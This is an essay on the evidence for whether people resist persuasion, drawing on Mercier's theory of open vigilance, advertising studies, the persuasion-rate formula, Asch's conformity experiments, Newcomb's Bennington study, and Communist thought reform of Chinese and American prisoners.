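# Are people hard to persuade? Evidence from armies, religions, cults, schools and political movements, and what it implies for AI

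## What it means to be hard to persuade

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force. People have long disagreed about how well it works. Greek critics of democracy held that a crowd will follow the first demagogue it hears, and many writers on the left later held that workers accept their conditions because they have absorbed the ideas of the ruling class. More recently, psychologists and political scientists have argued that, contrary to both views, most people are stubborn and most attempts at mass persuasion have little effect. The dispute now has practical importance because AI systems can argue with millions of people at a time, and some writers expect people to be too stubborn for these systems to persuade.

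Few people on either side deny that armies, churches, cults, schools and political parties have all taken in people with one set of loyalties and, some years later, had people with another. The two sides disagree about whether anyone changed their mind in between and, if so, what changed it.

### Mercier's argument

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2020) makes the fullest case that people are hard to persuade. He argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by priests, politicians or advertisers. The book grew out of *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a paper Mercier co-wrote. According to Harkness (2020) in the magazine UnHerd, people kept asking him afterwards about flat-earthers and Nazi voters, and each time he checked whether he had missed an example that would disprove the theory.

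The theory starts from the evolutionary argument that if listening had harmed listeners on average, natural selection would have favoured those who stopped paying attention, much as cave-dwelling animals lose their sight. Humans listen to one another all the time, so they must have some way of sorting good messages from bad. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Mercier gave the example of gazelles that leap on the spot when a pack of dogs approaches. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs benefit from treating the display as a sign of fitness.

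Mercier calls the mechanisms people use to sort what they are told "open vigilance". They are "open" because these checks let people accept more than they otherwise could. A chimpanzee will usually ignore a person who points to where something is, so it is harder to fool than a human but learns far less from others. Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and that trust depends on it. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide because everyone is paying some attention.

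The most basic check is for plausibility. A listener compares a claim with what she already believes and, by default, sets it aside if the two clash, as when someone reports an elephant in her back garden. A good argument can overcome that. Mercier describes laboratory studies in which people get a trick question in logic or mathematics wrong, feel sure of their answer, and give it up quite easily once someone shows them why it is wrong. Trust can also overcome it, if the speaker seems likely to know the truth and has reason to tell it. Someone who trusts her brother in general may still ignore his advice to fold at poker. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the experimental evidence for these checks. In a typical result, people guessing the length of the Nile move about a third of the way towards another person's guess when they learn of it, and if the two can talk, the better-informed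 one has more influence.

Some older evidence points the other way. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people accept whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. They showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each one with a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended later to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with sentences that would be informative even if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. The reply seems fair, though it implies that people are lax about claims that do not matter to them.

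This account is supposed to explain why mass persuasion fails. A commuter who sees an advertisement on the underground knows that the company wants her money, knows little about its competence, and gets no argument of any length. She can only check whether the claim seems plausible, so the advertisement can succeed with people who were already inclined to agree and with hardly anyone else. Tiredness doesn't help the advertiser either, because according to Mercier, tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds.

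Advertising gives Mercier some support. In *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) describe tests in which the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its television advertising across markets between 1962 and 1964. Sales rose both where the firm advertised more and where it advertised less, and the firm cut its advertising in most of its markets. Two large reviews of such experiments concluded that a large share of advertisements had no detectable effect, while a later one found a positive effect on average. In a test on more than a million and a half Yahoo users, the group assigned to see a retailer's advertisements bought 3% more than the control group, a difference too small to tell from chance. But that does not show the effect was zero, and an effect of a few per cent can be worth a good deal to a seller. Mercier accepts this, and says that where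 brands of toothpaste are nearly identical, a small nudge may repay its cost without persuading anyone of anything that matters.

He passes the same verdict on medieval preachers, presidential campaigns and Nazi propaganda, whose records need separate examination.

### What counts as a belief

Many people profess absurd things, which seems to contradict the view that people are hard to persuade. Mercier explains this by dividing beliefs into intuitive ones, which guide action, and reflective ones, which a person may hold with complete confidence but hardly act on. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents believes in a conspiracy intuitively, so she is frightened and keeps quiet. Someone who says publicly that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks believes it reflectively, and shows no sign of fearing that the CIA will come after him. Mercier thinks open vigilance filters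 intuitive beliefs strictly but lets many reflective ones through.

Wiblin suggested to Mercier that his theory shifts from claiming that people are not gullible to claiming that their gullibility does not count. Mercier partly agreed. He replied that people check more carefully when an error would harm them more, and that a false reflective belief usually does its holder no harm and may even win him friends.

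This is a reasonable claim about individuals, but it narrows the theory considerably when the subject is political or religious change. A person's opinion about a distant minority, a war or a party programme has very little effect on that person's life, and Mercier says that such beliefs can have dramatic consequences when many people hold them. So the theory gives the least reason to expect resistance to persuasion in politics and religion, where mass persuasion would do the most damage.

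Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, on an anthropology blog, makes a different criticism. The reviewer agrees that people are discriminating but denies that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Humans did not evolve among strangers addressing them through mass media, so the failure of posters and broadcasts is a poor test of how well one person can manipulate another. People who reject whatever clashes with their expectations can also be manipulated by anyone whose claims fit those expectations. Mercier opens his book with the story of a well-dressed man who got twenty euros from him by claiming to be a hospital doctor without cab fare. He says the trick worked because it is awkward to call a respectable person a fraud. The reviewer replies that every society has such conventions and people ready to exploit them, and that wary audiences may lead deceivers to become more skilled.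 Competing shamans, for example, put on more and more elaborate displays.

Wiblin raised a similar objection with Mercier, that minds adapted to village life might cope badly with the number of messages people now receive. Mercier agreed that there is a mismatch and compared it to diet. People in rich countries are surrounded by cheap calories, yet most of those who are overweight eat only about 10% more than they should. With information, he thinks the more common error is rejecting what is true. Nearly everyone who refuses vaccines has heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it.

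The reply partly answers the worry about modern media, but not the reviewer's point about manipulation at close quarters. Mercier's theory and the review are closer on that point than they look. If trust, apparent expertise and argument are what get a claim past the plausibility check, then a patient acquaintance who can supply them ought to be persuasive, and we can learn little about such a person from the record of leaflets and television spots.

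### Surroundings

Those who think people are easy to influence can point out that most people share the religion, the national loyalty and, to a large extent, the politics of the people around them. Pew Research Center reported in June 2025 that 91% of adults aged 18 to 54 worldwide still have the religion, or the lack of one, that they grew up with. For Hindus and Muslims the figure is 99%. In the United States, parents pass on party as well as faith, according to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* (2023). Deseret News reports that 82% of Protestant parents have a teenager who identifies as Protestant, 81% of Republican parents have a Republican teenager, and 89% of Democratic parents have a Democratic one. The match is close even in families where the parents had not made it a priority. Hardly any of these people can have reached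 their position independently of their upbringing.

The 91% figure also shows that childhood has much more influence on people's religion than the messages they hear later. Adults live for decades within reach of missionaries, atheists and neighbours of other faiths, and most never change religion. But the rate of leaving varies by country. In another 2025 study, covering 36 countries, Pew Research Center found that half of South Korean adults, 36% of Dutch adults and 28% of Americans no longer identify with their childhood religion.

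Both claims can be true because a stranger's message and a change of surroundings influence people differently. A person judges the message by the knowledge, friends and interests she already has. A childhood, a conscript's barracks or a move to another country changes that knowledge and those friends and interests. People can therefore be careful about what they accept and still have most of it settled by their surroundings. A girl in a devout household hears about God early and from everyone she has reason to trust, so later claims about God fit with what she knows and denials of God do not. If she had grown up in another faith, the same open vigilance, working as Mercier describes, would have led her to accept that faith instead.

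Groups can also change what people are rewarded for saying and doing, and belief may follow. Mercier cites sociologists of religion who found that people tend to join a group for its company and practical benefits and adopt its doctrine later. This blurs the line between persuading people and changing their incentives a little. A recruiter who persuades someone to come to dinner has changed their mind only slightly, as strangers do every day, but if the dinner leads to a month in the group's house, living there may bring them to accept the doctrine.

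### Six explanations for one change

Suppose 10% of the workers at a mill in a one-party state belong to the party, and five years later 60% do. They may have joined because speeches and pamphlets convinced them, which would be persuasion. If joining came with a change in their beliefs and in the group they identified with, it was also conversion, a term that applies to political movements as well as churches. Or perhaps no particular speech mattered, and young workers picked up the opinions and habits of the older workers around them. This is socialisation, in which people acquire beliefs from the people and institutions they live among.

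Another possibility is that the manager made membership a condition of promotion. Workers who signed for that reason were complying, which means doing what someone demanded whether or not they believed in it. Compliance doesn't rule out belief, since a worker who believed in the party would sign the same form.

Preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term, is narrower. It means stating a view one does not hold for fear of the consequences of stating one's real view, and it can happen without anyone giving an order. Mill workers who all doubt the party can seem to be believers, even to one another, if each praises it because the others do. Kuran used this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed secure until shortly before they fell. An extreme form occurs among people close to dictators. Mercier interprets North Korean claims that the country's leader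 could teleport as attempts to prove loyalty by saying something that makes the speaker look ridiculous to everybody else.

Finally, the mill may have hired party members and lost its doubters to other employers, in which case nobody changed. This is a selection effect, a difference that arises because of who joined or who stayed. It is the easiest of the six to overlook, because an observer who counts members in the first year and the fifth gets the same numbers whether or not anyone changed.

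Private answers help to separate belief from display. If workers praise the party at meetings but criticize it in a diary or an anonymous survey, the praise was insincere. Under a dictatorship, however, few people believe that a survey is anonymous. What people do once the pressure ends is also evidence. Members who leave the party in the week the government falls were probably just complying, while those who keep paying dues when membership only causes them trouble probably believed in it. But a new pressure often replaces the old one. A soldier in enemy captivity has reason to say that his captors convinced him, and once he is home he has strong reason to deny it.

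Random assignment is the best remedy for selection effects. If a lottery decides which workers attend the party's evening classes, those who attend and those who don't will be alike on average at the start, and a later difference between them comes from the classes. Such lotteries are rare in history, but there are sometimes near substitutes, such as a transmitter whose signal reaches one valley and misses the next. Without either, a researcher can follow the same people over time and see whether those who later joined already differed from the rest.

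Random assignment shows only that something changed what the researcher measured, and what people do is an unreliable guide to what they think. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, for example, an experimenter told participants to give another person what looked like dangerous electric shocks, and about 60% are usually said to have continued to the end. Many participants said afterwards that they had suspected a set-up, and they were the most likely to have continued. Only about a quarter of those without doubts did so, according to Wiblin's summary of Mercier's book, so continuing was not good evidence that a participant believed the shocks were real.

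### The persuasion rate

Where a study has a treatment group and a control group, there is a standard way to say how persuasive a message was. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced it in 2007, and the survey by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, which appeared in final form in 2010, expresses dozens of results in its terms. The persuasion rate is the share of people who change because of a message, among those whom it reached and who were not already convinced:

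f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here f is the persuasion rate in per cent. yT is the share of the treatment group that ends up holding the view or doing the thing in question, and yC is the same share in the control group. eT and eC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that received the message. y0 is the share that would have held the view without the message. All the shares are fractions between 0 and 1.

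If a message reaches a share e of a group, the share who end up agreeing is y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), with f written as a fraction. The first term is the people who would have agreed anyway, and the second is the fraction f of the unconvinced people whom the message reached. Subtracting this equation for one group from the same equation for the other gives the formula.

Suppose a message reaches half of a treatment group and none of a control group, and 34% of the treatment group then hold a view, compared with 30% of the control group. The raw difference is 4 points. Since only half of the treatment group received the message, the effect on those who did is 0.04/0.5, or 8 points. If 30 of every 100 recipients would have held the view anyway, the message persuaded 8 of the other 70, so f is about 11%. Both figures are correct, but a campaign manager would be more interested in the 4-point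 gain and a psychologist in the 11%.

Researchers usually don't observe y0, so they use yC instead. This makes little difference to f when few people in the control group got the message. In the example, if 10% of the control group and 60% of the treatment group had got it, y0 would be 29.2% and f would still be about 11%.

The correction can be very large. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point, when only 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people would vote anyway. The persuasion rate is then 50%. They also cite a 1926 study in which Harold Gosnell sent 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote and sent nothing to 2,700 others. Of those sent the card, 42% registered, compared with 33% of the others, which gives a persuasion rate of 13.4%. Such a reminder changes no one's convictions, but it still counts as persuasion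 under this measure, because researchers can choose any behaviour as the outcome.

The formula also assumes that chance decides whom the message reaches. Suppose that in the example the message reached the more sceptical half of the treatment group, where 10% already held the view, compared with 50% in the other half. The average is still 30% and the formula still gives 11%, but the 4 converts now come from 45 unconvinced people, so the true rate is about 9%. If the 4 converts had instead come from the sympathetic half, the true rate would have been 16%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal rate as the probability that someone who would not act without the message acts with it, and shows that the usual measure generally fails to estimate this rate and often overstates it.

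DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude payment and coercion from their definition of persuasion, so the rate suits a leaflet or a broadcast much better than an army or a school. One could still compute it for a school by treating enrolment as exposure, but the result would combine the effects of the lessons, the teachers' authority, the other pupils and the penalties for wrong answers, and would not show which of them was responsible.

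## Group pressure: Asch's line experiments and Bennington College

Schools and armies influence people through lessons, rewards, penalties and peers all at once. In the early 1950s Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, designed an experiment that mostly isolated the influence of peers. His participants heard other students state a plainly false opinion without arguing for it or threatening anyone who disagreed.

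### The line experiments

In Asch's experiment (*Studies of Independence and Conformity*, 1956), a student who had agreed to take part in a test of visual judgement found six to eight others waiting. They left him the second-to-last seat, so he would hear nearly everyone else answer first. The experimenter put up one card with a single line and another with three numbered lines, one of which matched the single line in length. Each student called out the number of the matching line.

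Everyone agreed in the first two rounds. In the third, the other people in the participant's group all gave the same wrong answer, naming a line that was three-quarters of an inch too long. They were Asch's accomplices, and they did this in 12 of the 18 rounds, as they had rehearsed. Asch had told them to speak firmly but not to look at the participant or act surprised at his answers.

In those 12 rounds, the 123 participants, all white male students, gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong less than 1% of the time. Twenty-nine of the participants never followed the group, 6 followed it every time, and about half gave between one and seven wrong answers.

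Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reports experiments that varied the size of the majority and whether anyone else dissented from it. A single opponent had almost no effect. Participants were wrong 13.6% of the time with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but adding more, up to 15, made little further difference. An ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Even when the dissenter chose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's, participants were wrong only 9% of the time. If an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level seen without an ally. They rose less if he left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

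### What the participants believed

People cite these results as evidence of both conformity and independence. The British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance* reports that 76% of participants went along with a wrong answer at least once, but 95% contradicted the group at least once, and 63% of all answers in the critical rounds were correct. Asch concluded that the lines influenced the answers more than the group did. Textbook writers have mostly emphasized conformity. According to The Psychologist, Griggs reviewed 20 introductory textbooks and found only one that reported that most answers went against the majority.

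Both descriptions are accurate. People judging alone almost never make these mistakes, so the group clearly caused them. But this does not show that a group can make most people say anything it likes, let alone believe it.

When Asch interviewed the participants afterwards, some who had yielded said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Some had not wanted to spoil his results. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Other participants came to believe that the group was right but kept contradicting it because they thought it their duty to report what they saw. So participants' spoken answers did not reliably show what they believed, whether they yielded or not.

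In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which people treat what others say as evidence about the world, from normative influence, in which they try to meet others' expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule. Normative influence should weaken when nobody can tell who gave which answer. When Asch had the accomplices speak but let the participant write his answers down, errors fell sharply, which suggests that much of the original effect was compliance. The result with the inaccurate ally also suggests this, though less clearly, because a third opinion makes it less embarrassing to disagree but also shows that somebody must be misjudging the lines.

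Milgram's obedience experiments show the gap between behaviour and belief more starkly. In the version he published in 1963, many of the men who continued to the end sweated, trembled or asked to stop. They obeyed without being convinced that shocking the man in the next room was right. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to the end, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than they reported, which they would have had no reason to do if they agreed with the orders.

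### Replications, payment and politics

Asch's result has held up, although the effect in later studies is usually somewhat smaller. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined the results of 133 experiments on 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants followed the group in 29% of critical rounds, and in 25% where researchers had copied Asch's method closely. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Conformity was higher in countries where people put more weight on group interests. Bond and Smith caution against calling this submissiveness, since in some cultures it is good manners to agree in public and disagree in private.

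Across the 133 experiments, participants conformed about as much when the majority would never learn their answers as when they answered publicly, although a difference was expected. This counts against the view that the effect is all compliance, but only 14 of the experiments kept the answers private, and the experiments differed in other ways too. Asch's own comparison is a cleaner test because it changed little besides the way participants answered. Most likely, some participants doubted their eyes, and others doubted the group but did not say so.

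Participants in Asch's experiment gained nothing by answering correctly, so they may have yielded because they did not much care about being right. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested this with 202 students at the University of Bern. Each student was grouped with five accomplices, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Unpaid students were wrong in 33% of those rounds, close to Asch's figure. Students randomly assigned to receive a Swiss franc for each correct answer were wrong in 25%. The payment reduced errors by about a quarter, and a larger one might have reduced them further.

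Earlier experiments with payment gave mixed results. In one that Franzen and Mader describe, Baron and colleagues offered $20 to the most accurate participants. The offer roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people who want to be right rely on others only when they can't see the answer clearly themselves. Political questions are more like the hard task, because hardly anyone can check the answers by looking.

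The Bern students also answered five political questions aloud, after hearing the accomplices all give the same randomly chosen answer, "yes" or "no". When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of students said so too, compared with 29% who said so when the group said "no". Averaged over the five questions, the gap was 38 percentage points. If the group swayed the same share of students in both directions, and nobody disagreed out of defiance, then 38% of students said whatever the group said, and this is also the persuasion rate if the group's answers are treated as the message.

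That is nearly three times the rate for Gosnell's reminder card, but Gosnell counted people who had gone out and registered, while Franzen and Mader counted what students said seconds later with the group still in the room. The questions were broad, and Franzen and Mader acknowledge that some students may have given them little thought. The students also had no stake in any of the answers. Mercier expects people to check such beliefs least, so his theory can accommodate the result.

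Some evidence suggests that group discussion changes opinions more than information does. In Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, 38% of participants changed their position on a local political issue after discussing it in a group for 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% of a control group that received written information against their view. The study had only 58 participants, however. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite work by Levitan and Verhulst, who found that people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group that unanimously disagreed with them, which would be hard to explain if they had merely been polite.

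### Bennington College

Even in these studies, the group meets for less than an hour. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied a group that surrounded its members for up to four years. In the 1930s he taught at Bennington College, a small, expensive women's college in Vermont that had opened in 1932. Most of the students came from well-off, conservative families. Their teachers were mostly young and liberal, and thought such sheltered students ought to learn about the Depression and the politics of the day.

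Newcomb's *Personality and Social Change* (1943) includes a straw poll that he took before the presidential election of 1936:

| Preferred candidate | First-year students | Second-year students | Third- and fourth-year students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alf Landon, Republican | 62% | 43% | 15% |
| Franklin Roosevelt, Democrat | 29% | 43% | 54% |
| The Socialist or the Communist | 9% | 15% | 30% |

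First-year students voted much as their parents did. The older students did not, although most of their parents also preferred Landon.

Newcomb explained the change with the concept of a reference group, a group whose standards a person uses to judge herself and whose approval she wants. People can belong to a group without treating it this way. All Bennington students belonged to the college, but in Newcomb's account those who moved to the left were the ones who had come to care what others there thought of them. Those who stayed conservative often kept their parents or a few like-minded friends as their reference group, and some hardly noticed how liberal the other students were.

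He supported this by asking students whom they would choose to represent the college at a gathering with other colleges. The students named most often tended to be among the least conservative, so liberal views were associated with standing on campus. Similarly, Bond and Smith found that participants in the American experiments conformed less when the majority came from a group they did not belong to.

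One student's account suggests that a wish for approval could lead to real conviction, and not only to repeating liberal opinions to be popular. She told Newcomb that she had at first become a liberal for the prestige, but remained one because she came to think the problems themselves were important.

A Bennington student also had teachers who taught her about those problems. Asch doubted that one can usually change a person's judgement of something without first changing what that person knows or assumes about it. At Bennington, students' knowledge and judgements changed together. A student heard arguments for the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, from people she admired and whose approval she wanted. Newcomb's evidence on reputation shows that students could have been motivated by approval, but he had no comparison group that received the same teaching without the social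 rewards.

### Self-selection and the swing to Roosevelt

The students may have moved towards Roosevelt with the rest of the country, but a national trend does not easily explain a 47-point gap between first-year students and seniors on the same day, because both groups lived through the same events. The trend was also much too small, as Roosevelt's share of the popular vote rose only from 57% in 1932 to 61% in 1936.

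Students elsewhere were not deserting the Republicans in such numbers either. The Harvard Crimson's *Roosevelt's Lead in South and West* (1936) reported a poll of colleges across the country in which Roosevelt received 38,977 votes and Landon 35,702, giving Roosevelt 52% of the votes cast for the two men. His share by the same measure was 78% among Bennington's third- and fourth-year students.

Vassar, another women's college, is a closer comparison. In a straw poll of 916 students there in October 1936, Landon got 60% and Roosevelt 28%. This was almost exactly the split among Bennington's first-year students, though the Vassar figures cover students in every year. Vassar's faculty had voted for Roosevelt, so having teachers who supported him was evidently not enough to persuade most students. Bennington's teachers may have had more influence because the college was smaller and newer, and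 its students and teachers lived more closely together. Without separate figures for each class year at Vassar, though, we can't rule out that its students also moved toward Roosevelt, but less than Bennington's did.

Self-selection is harder to dismiss. The older students had entered when the college was newest and most experimental, so they may have been more adventurous from the start, and conservatives may have been more likely to leave early. Newcomb addressed part of this problem by testing the same women repeatedly between 1935 and 1939. He found that individuals became less conservative during their time at college, which differences between entering classes cannot explain. He also surveyed students at Williams and Skidmore, two other colleges in the region, where the older students differed much less from the newcomers.

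The women who chose Bennington may still have been unusually ready to change, and would have moved left at any college that gave them the chance. Only random assignment, which some armies have used to allocate soldiers to shared rooms, could rule this out. But Bennington would have had to attract students who voted like their Republican parents on arrival and were about to stop, which would be an odd pattern of selection. More plausibly, the college caused a large part of the change, and had a greater effect on women who were open to it.

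### Friends and husbands

Many of the students did not return to their families' politics after graduating, which suggests they had not only been saying what was popular on campus. Newcomb and three colleagues traced many of them around 1960 and reported the results in *Persistence and Change* (1967). About 60% had preferred Kennedy to Nixon in the 1960 election, far more than expected for prosperous women from families like theirs. A woman's views on leaving college were also a good guide to her views more than twenty years later. In *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991), Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb followed the women up to 1984, when most were around seventy, and found that they were still more liberal than other women of similar age and education.

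Newcomb thought the women's opinions had lasted partly because of the company they kept after Bennington, not simply because four years there had fixed them for life. Many of the women who stayed liberal had married men who were liberal for their class and had made friends who shared their politics, so they still had a reference group like the one at college. Those who drifted back tended to have conservative husbands. Sociologists give friendship a similar role in religious recruitment. Asch's participants also found it much easier to contradict a majority if they had one ally, and lost most of that independence when the ally changed sides.

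However, the women chose these husbands and friends, and those who had become committed liberals probably looked for people who agreed with them. A woman's convictions could therefore have led her to marry a liberal, as well as being strengthened by the marriage. The follow-ups are good evidence that the change went beyond compliance, because the women had nothing to gain from pleasing Bennington in the decades after graduation. The follow-ups are weaker evidence of how long the same convictions would have lasted in women who had to return to their parents' social circle.

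## Soldiers and prisoners in China, Korea and Norway

The Bennington students chose their college and could leave it, but an army can hold conscripts and prisoners in surroundings they would never have volunteered for. In an extreme case, the Chinese civil war of 1946 to 1949, the Communists' People's Liberation Army (PLA) defeated Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists partly with soldiers it had captured from them.

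### Captured Nationalists in the Communist army

Former captives made up about half of the PLA's 5.2 million troops by the end of May 1950, according to *"Liberated Soldiers" Gave Their Lives for the People* (Ma Shen, 2021). In October 1945 the Party leadership had ordered its forces to take in every able-bodied prisoner they could win over. In August 1947 Mao Zedong reported that his army in the north-west had fought for more than five months with captives as its only reinforcements. China Culture Daily (2010) separately counts 1.88 million Nationalists, including about 1,500 generals, who changed sides, surrendered or accepted peaceful reorganisation.

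Both articles celebrate the Party's achievements, and their totals are more trustworthy than their explanations. China Culture Daily claims, for example, that a single political instructor could completely reform a company of a hundred or more men. The number of captives who later deserted is much less certain than the totals. A man who stayed did not necessarily believe in the cause, since he may have had no money, no way home and no other source of food.

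The historian David Cheng Chang (2011), in *To Return Home or "Return to Taiwan"*, describes how the PLA dealt with former Nationalist troops in south-west China, where it held 932,600 of them at the end of 1949. It first sorted them, sending home the old, the weak and the peasants from units that the Nationalists had hastily formed in the last months of the war. It put most other soldiers into its own ranks and sent their officers to special schools. It chose to keep vagrants and "hooligans", apparently because it could watch them better inside the army than outside.

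The Nationalist 95th Army, with 11,189 soldiers and 1,531 officers, changed sides in December 1949. Thirty Communist officers arrived in March 1950, and 250 more soon joined them. They replaced the chain of command with committees and sent everyone from company commander up elsewhere for re-education. They banned beatings, improved living conditions and stopped commanders from claiming pay for soldiers who did not exist. Then they held "speak bitterness" meetings, where soldiers described what they had suffered under landlords and their old officers, and the Communist officers taught them to explain it in terms of class. A conscript who had blamed his troubles on bad luck or one cruel sergeant heard dozens of similar stories and was taught that they had a common cause. Mao (1948), in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, gave such meetings much of the credit for the Communist army's political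 progress, along with "three check-ups" on each man's class origin, performance of duty and will to fight.

The Party also redistributed land, so a poor soldier might learn that his family now had fields of its own. Wang (2005), in *On Mobilising Recruits in the Old Liberated Areas*, uses evidence from a county in Shandong province to argue that men enlisted because the Party's village organisations, which land reform had strengthened, set about recruiting them. Party historians used to say that peasants who received land naturally wanted to fight for it. Wang disagrees, citing officials who complained that recruiting became harder after land reform because peasants wanted to stay at home and enjoy what they had gained. One former village head stuck medicinal plasters on his face to look too ill to carry stretchers.

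Soldiers in the army had hardly any time to themselves. Luo Shiqing, a clerk in the 95th Army whom the PLA made an instructor, later described the routine to American interrogators. Each squad contained small groups that might meet four or five times a day, usually led by a member of the Party or its Youth League. Every evening the squad reviewed the day's work, and its members criticised themselves and each other. Once a week they confessed their mistakes, and anyone who concealed one could expect the others to reveal it. A man who had not improved after three such meetings had to go before the whole platoon, though this seldom happened.

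Instructors also told the men not to talk about each other in private. In Asch's experiment, a single ally restored most of a participant's independence. A soldier who could complain only in front of the whole squad had little chance of finding out whether he had an ally, even if half the squad agreed with him.

### Converts and pretenders

Some of these men did change their beliefs. He Rui was a 16-year-old conscript in the Nationalist army, where officers regularly beat and insulted him. In the PLA he got four dishes and a soup at each meal, and he ate 120 dumplings at his first dumpling dinner. Three months after joining, he saw his old squad leader limping past in a column of prisoners, ran over and started shouting at him. His new squad leader stopped him because the rules forbade mistreating prisoners, and that evening He Rui had to criticise himself in front of the squad. He became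 a Party member within a year and attacked tanks with hand grenades in Korea. When Chang interviewed him some sixty years later, he still spoke fondly of the army's meetings.

The Communists told He that the old army abused the poor and that theirs did not, and he had seen both for himself, so they could convert him without bypassing his judgement. In Mercier's terms, the claim was plausible and came from people who had given him reason to trust them. The PLA had removed every rival source of information, but it had also treated him much better than the old army had.

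He may not have been typical. Luo thought the meetings produced very few converts, and that most men were "either indifferent or pretended to believe what they were taught". A cadet from one of the officers' schools estimated that about a fifth of its graduates were converts. Both men were talking to American interrogators, who would have welcomed these answers. But Mao had similar doubts, and warned in 1949 that submitting would not rid men of their counter-revolutionary thoughts. Chang considers it nearly impossible to tell true conversion from feigned compliance in these records.

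The case of Wang Zunming, a Nationalist officer from a landowning family, shows how convincing the pretence could be. His school woke its students at 5 a.m. and kept them in lectures, discussions and criticism sessions until a roll call at 8.30 in the evening, when the leader praised or blamed each man for that day's behaviour. The students wrote out their life histories repeatedly, and the school filed every confession. Wang admitted to rapes he had not committed, because he noticed that the instructors expected such confessions from every Nationalist. Then four soldiers came to take him back to his home district, where he expected to be killed. In a panic he wrote to his former troops, whom he had once led in an escape attempt, telling them he had given up his old ideas and they should too. Later he carried sacks of more than 150 pounds up a slope until he spat blood, and an instructor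 finally praised his proletarian spirit.

Three years later Wang was one of the most powerful anti-Communist leaders in the prison camps of Korea, controlling more than 8,000 men. He told this story to American social scientists in the camps, where he had good reason to play down any sympathy he had once felt for the Communists. Even so, he had evidently not become a Communist. The school had made him say what it wanted and lose the trust of his troops, which may have been all it needed.

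### American prisoners and "brainwashing"

The Communists called this programme of confession, study and group criticism "thought reform". Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had worked in wartime intelligence, introduced English readers to the word "brainwashing" in the Miami Daily News in September 1950. He was translating a colloquial Chinese expression, *xi nao*, or "wash brain", and writing about what the Communists were doing to Chinese citizens. But the Korean War had begun that June, and by the end of the year China was fighting the United States there. According to *Real Manchurian Candidates*, a historical study, Hunter's stories came to seem prescient when American prisoners renounced their political loyalties and called for peace, and 21 of them chose to stay with the Communists. Captured airmen also confessed to dropping germ bombs, but the United States denied using them.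 The CIA had been experimenting secretly with drugs and hypnosis since about 1950. In April 1953 its head, Allen Dulles, gave a speech on "brain warfare", and the agency started a larger programme of such experiments, MKUltra.

About 7,100 Americans had become prisoners, and some 2,700 died in captivity, most of them in the first year from hunger, cold and disease. The Chinese took over the main camps in 1951, improved conditions and set out to re-educate the survivors. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953 and described the programme in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). The guards separated officers from enlisted men and removed anyone who emerged as a leader. They held back letters from home, especially cheerful ones, and made the men sit through hours of lectures and write about their lives. They recruited informers, so the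 prisoners stopped trusting each other. A man who signed a petition or recorded a broadcast might get cigarettes, better food or his mail. Much of this resembles what the PLA did with the 95th Army, but the Americans spoke another language, had grown up with other politics and expected to go home.

Estimates of how many prisoners collaborated depend on what counts as collaboration. In a 1956 study for the US Army, Julius Segal classed about 15% of returned prisoners as collaborators and 5% as determined resisters, with the rest in between. The journalist Eugene Kinkead wrote that nearly one in three had collaborated in some way, which could include signing a peace appeal. The Defense Department reported in 1955 that only 192 of the roughly 4,400 men who came back could be charged with serious offences.

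On any of these counts, far more men collaborated than stayed behind, and the 21 were about one in 200 of the survivors. Not all of the 21 were converts. Some had informed on other prisoners and feared what would happen to them at home. Two other men had at first refused to return but changed their minds, and the Army court-martialled both. Clarence Adams, one of three Black soldiers among the 21, said he wanted to escape American racism, which he had known about long before Chinese instructors brought it up. Most of the 21 eventually came back to the West. Schein concluded that the Chinese had been fairly successful at getting prisoners to collaborate but had changed few men's beliefs. Returning prisoners had a motive to hide any Communist sympathies from him, but for decades afterwards there was little sign of a large hidden group of converts.

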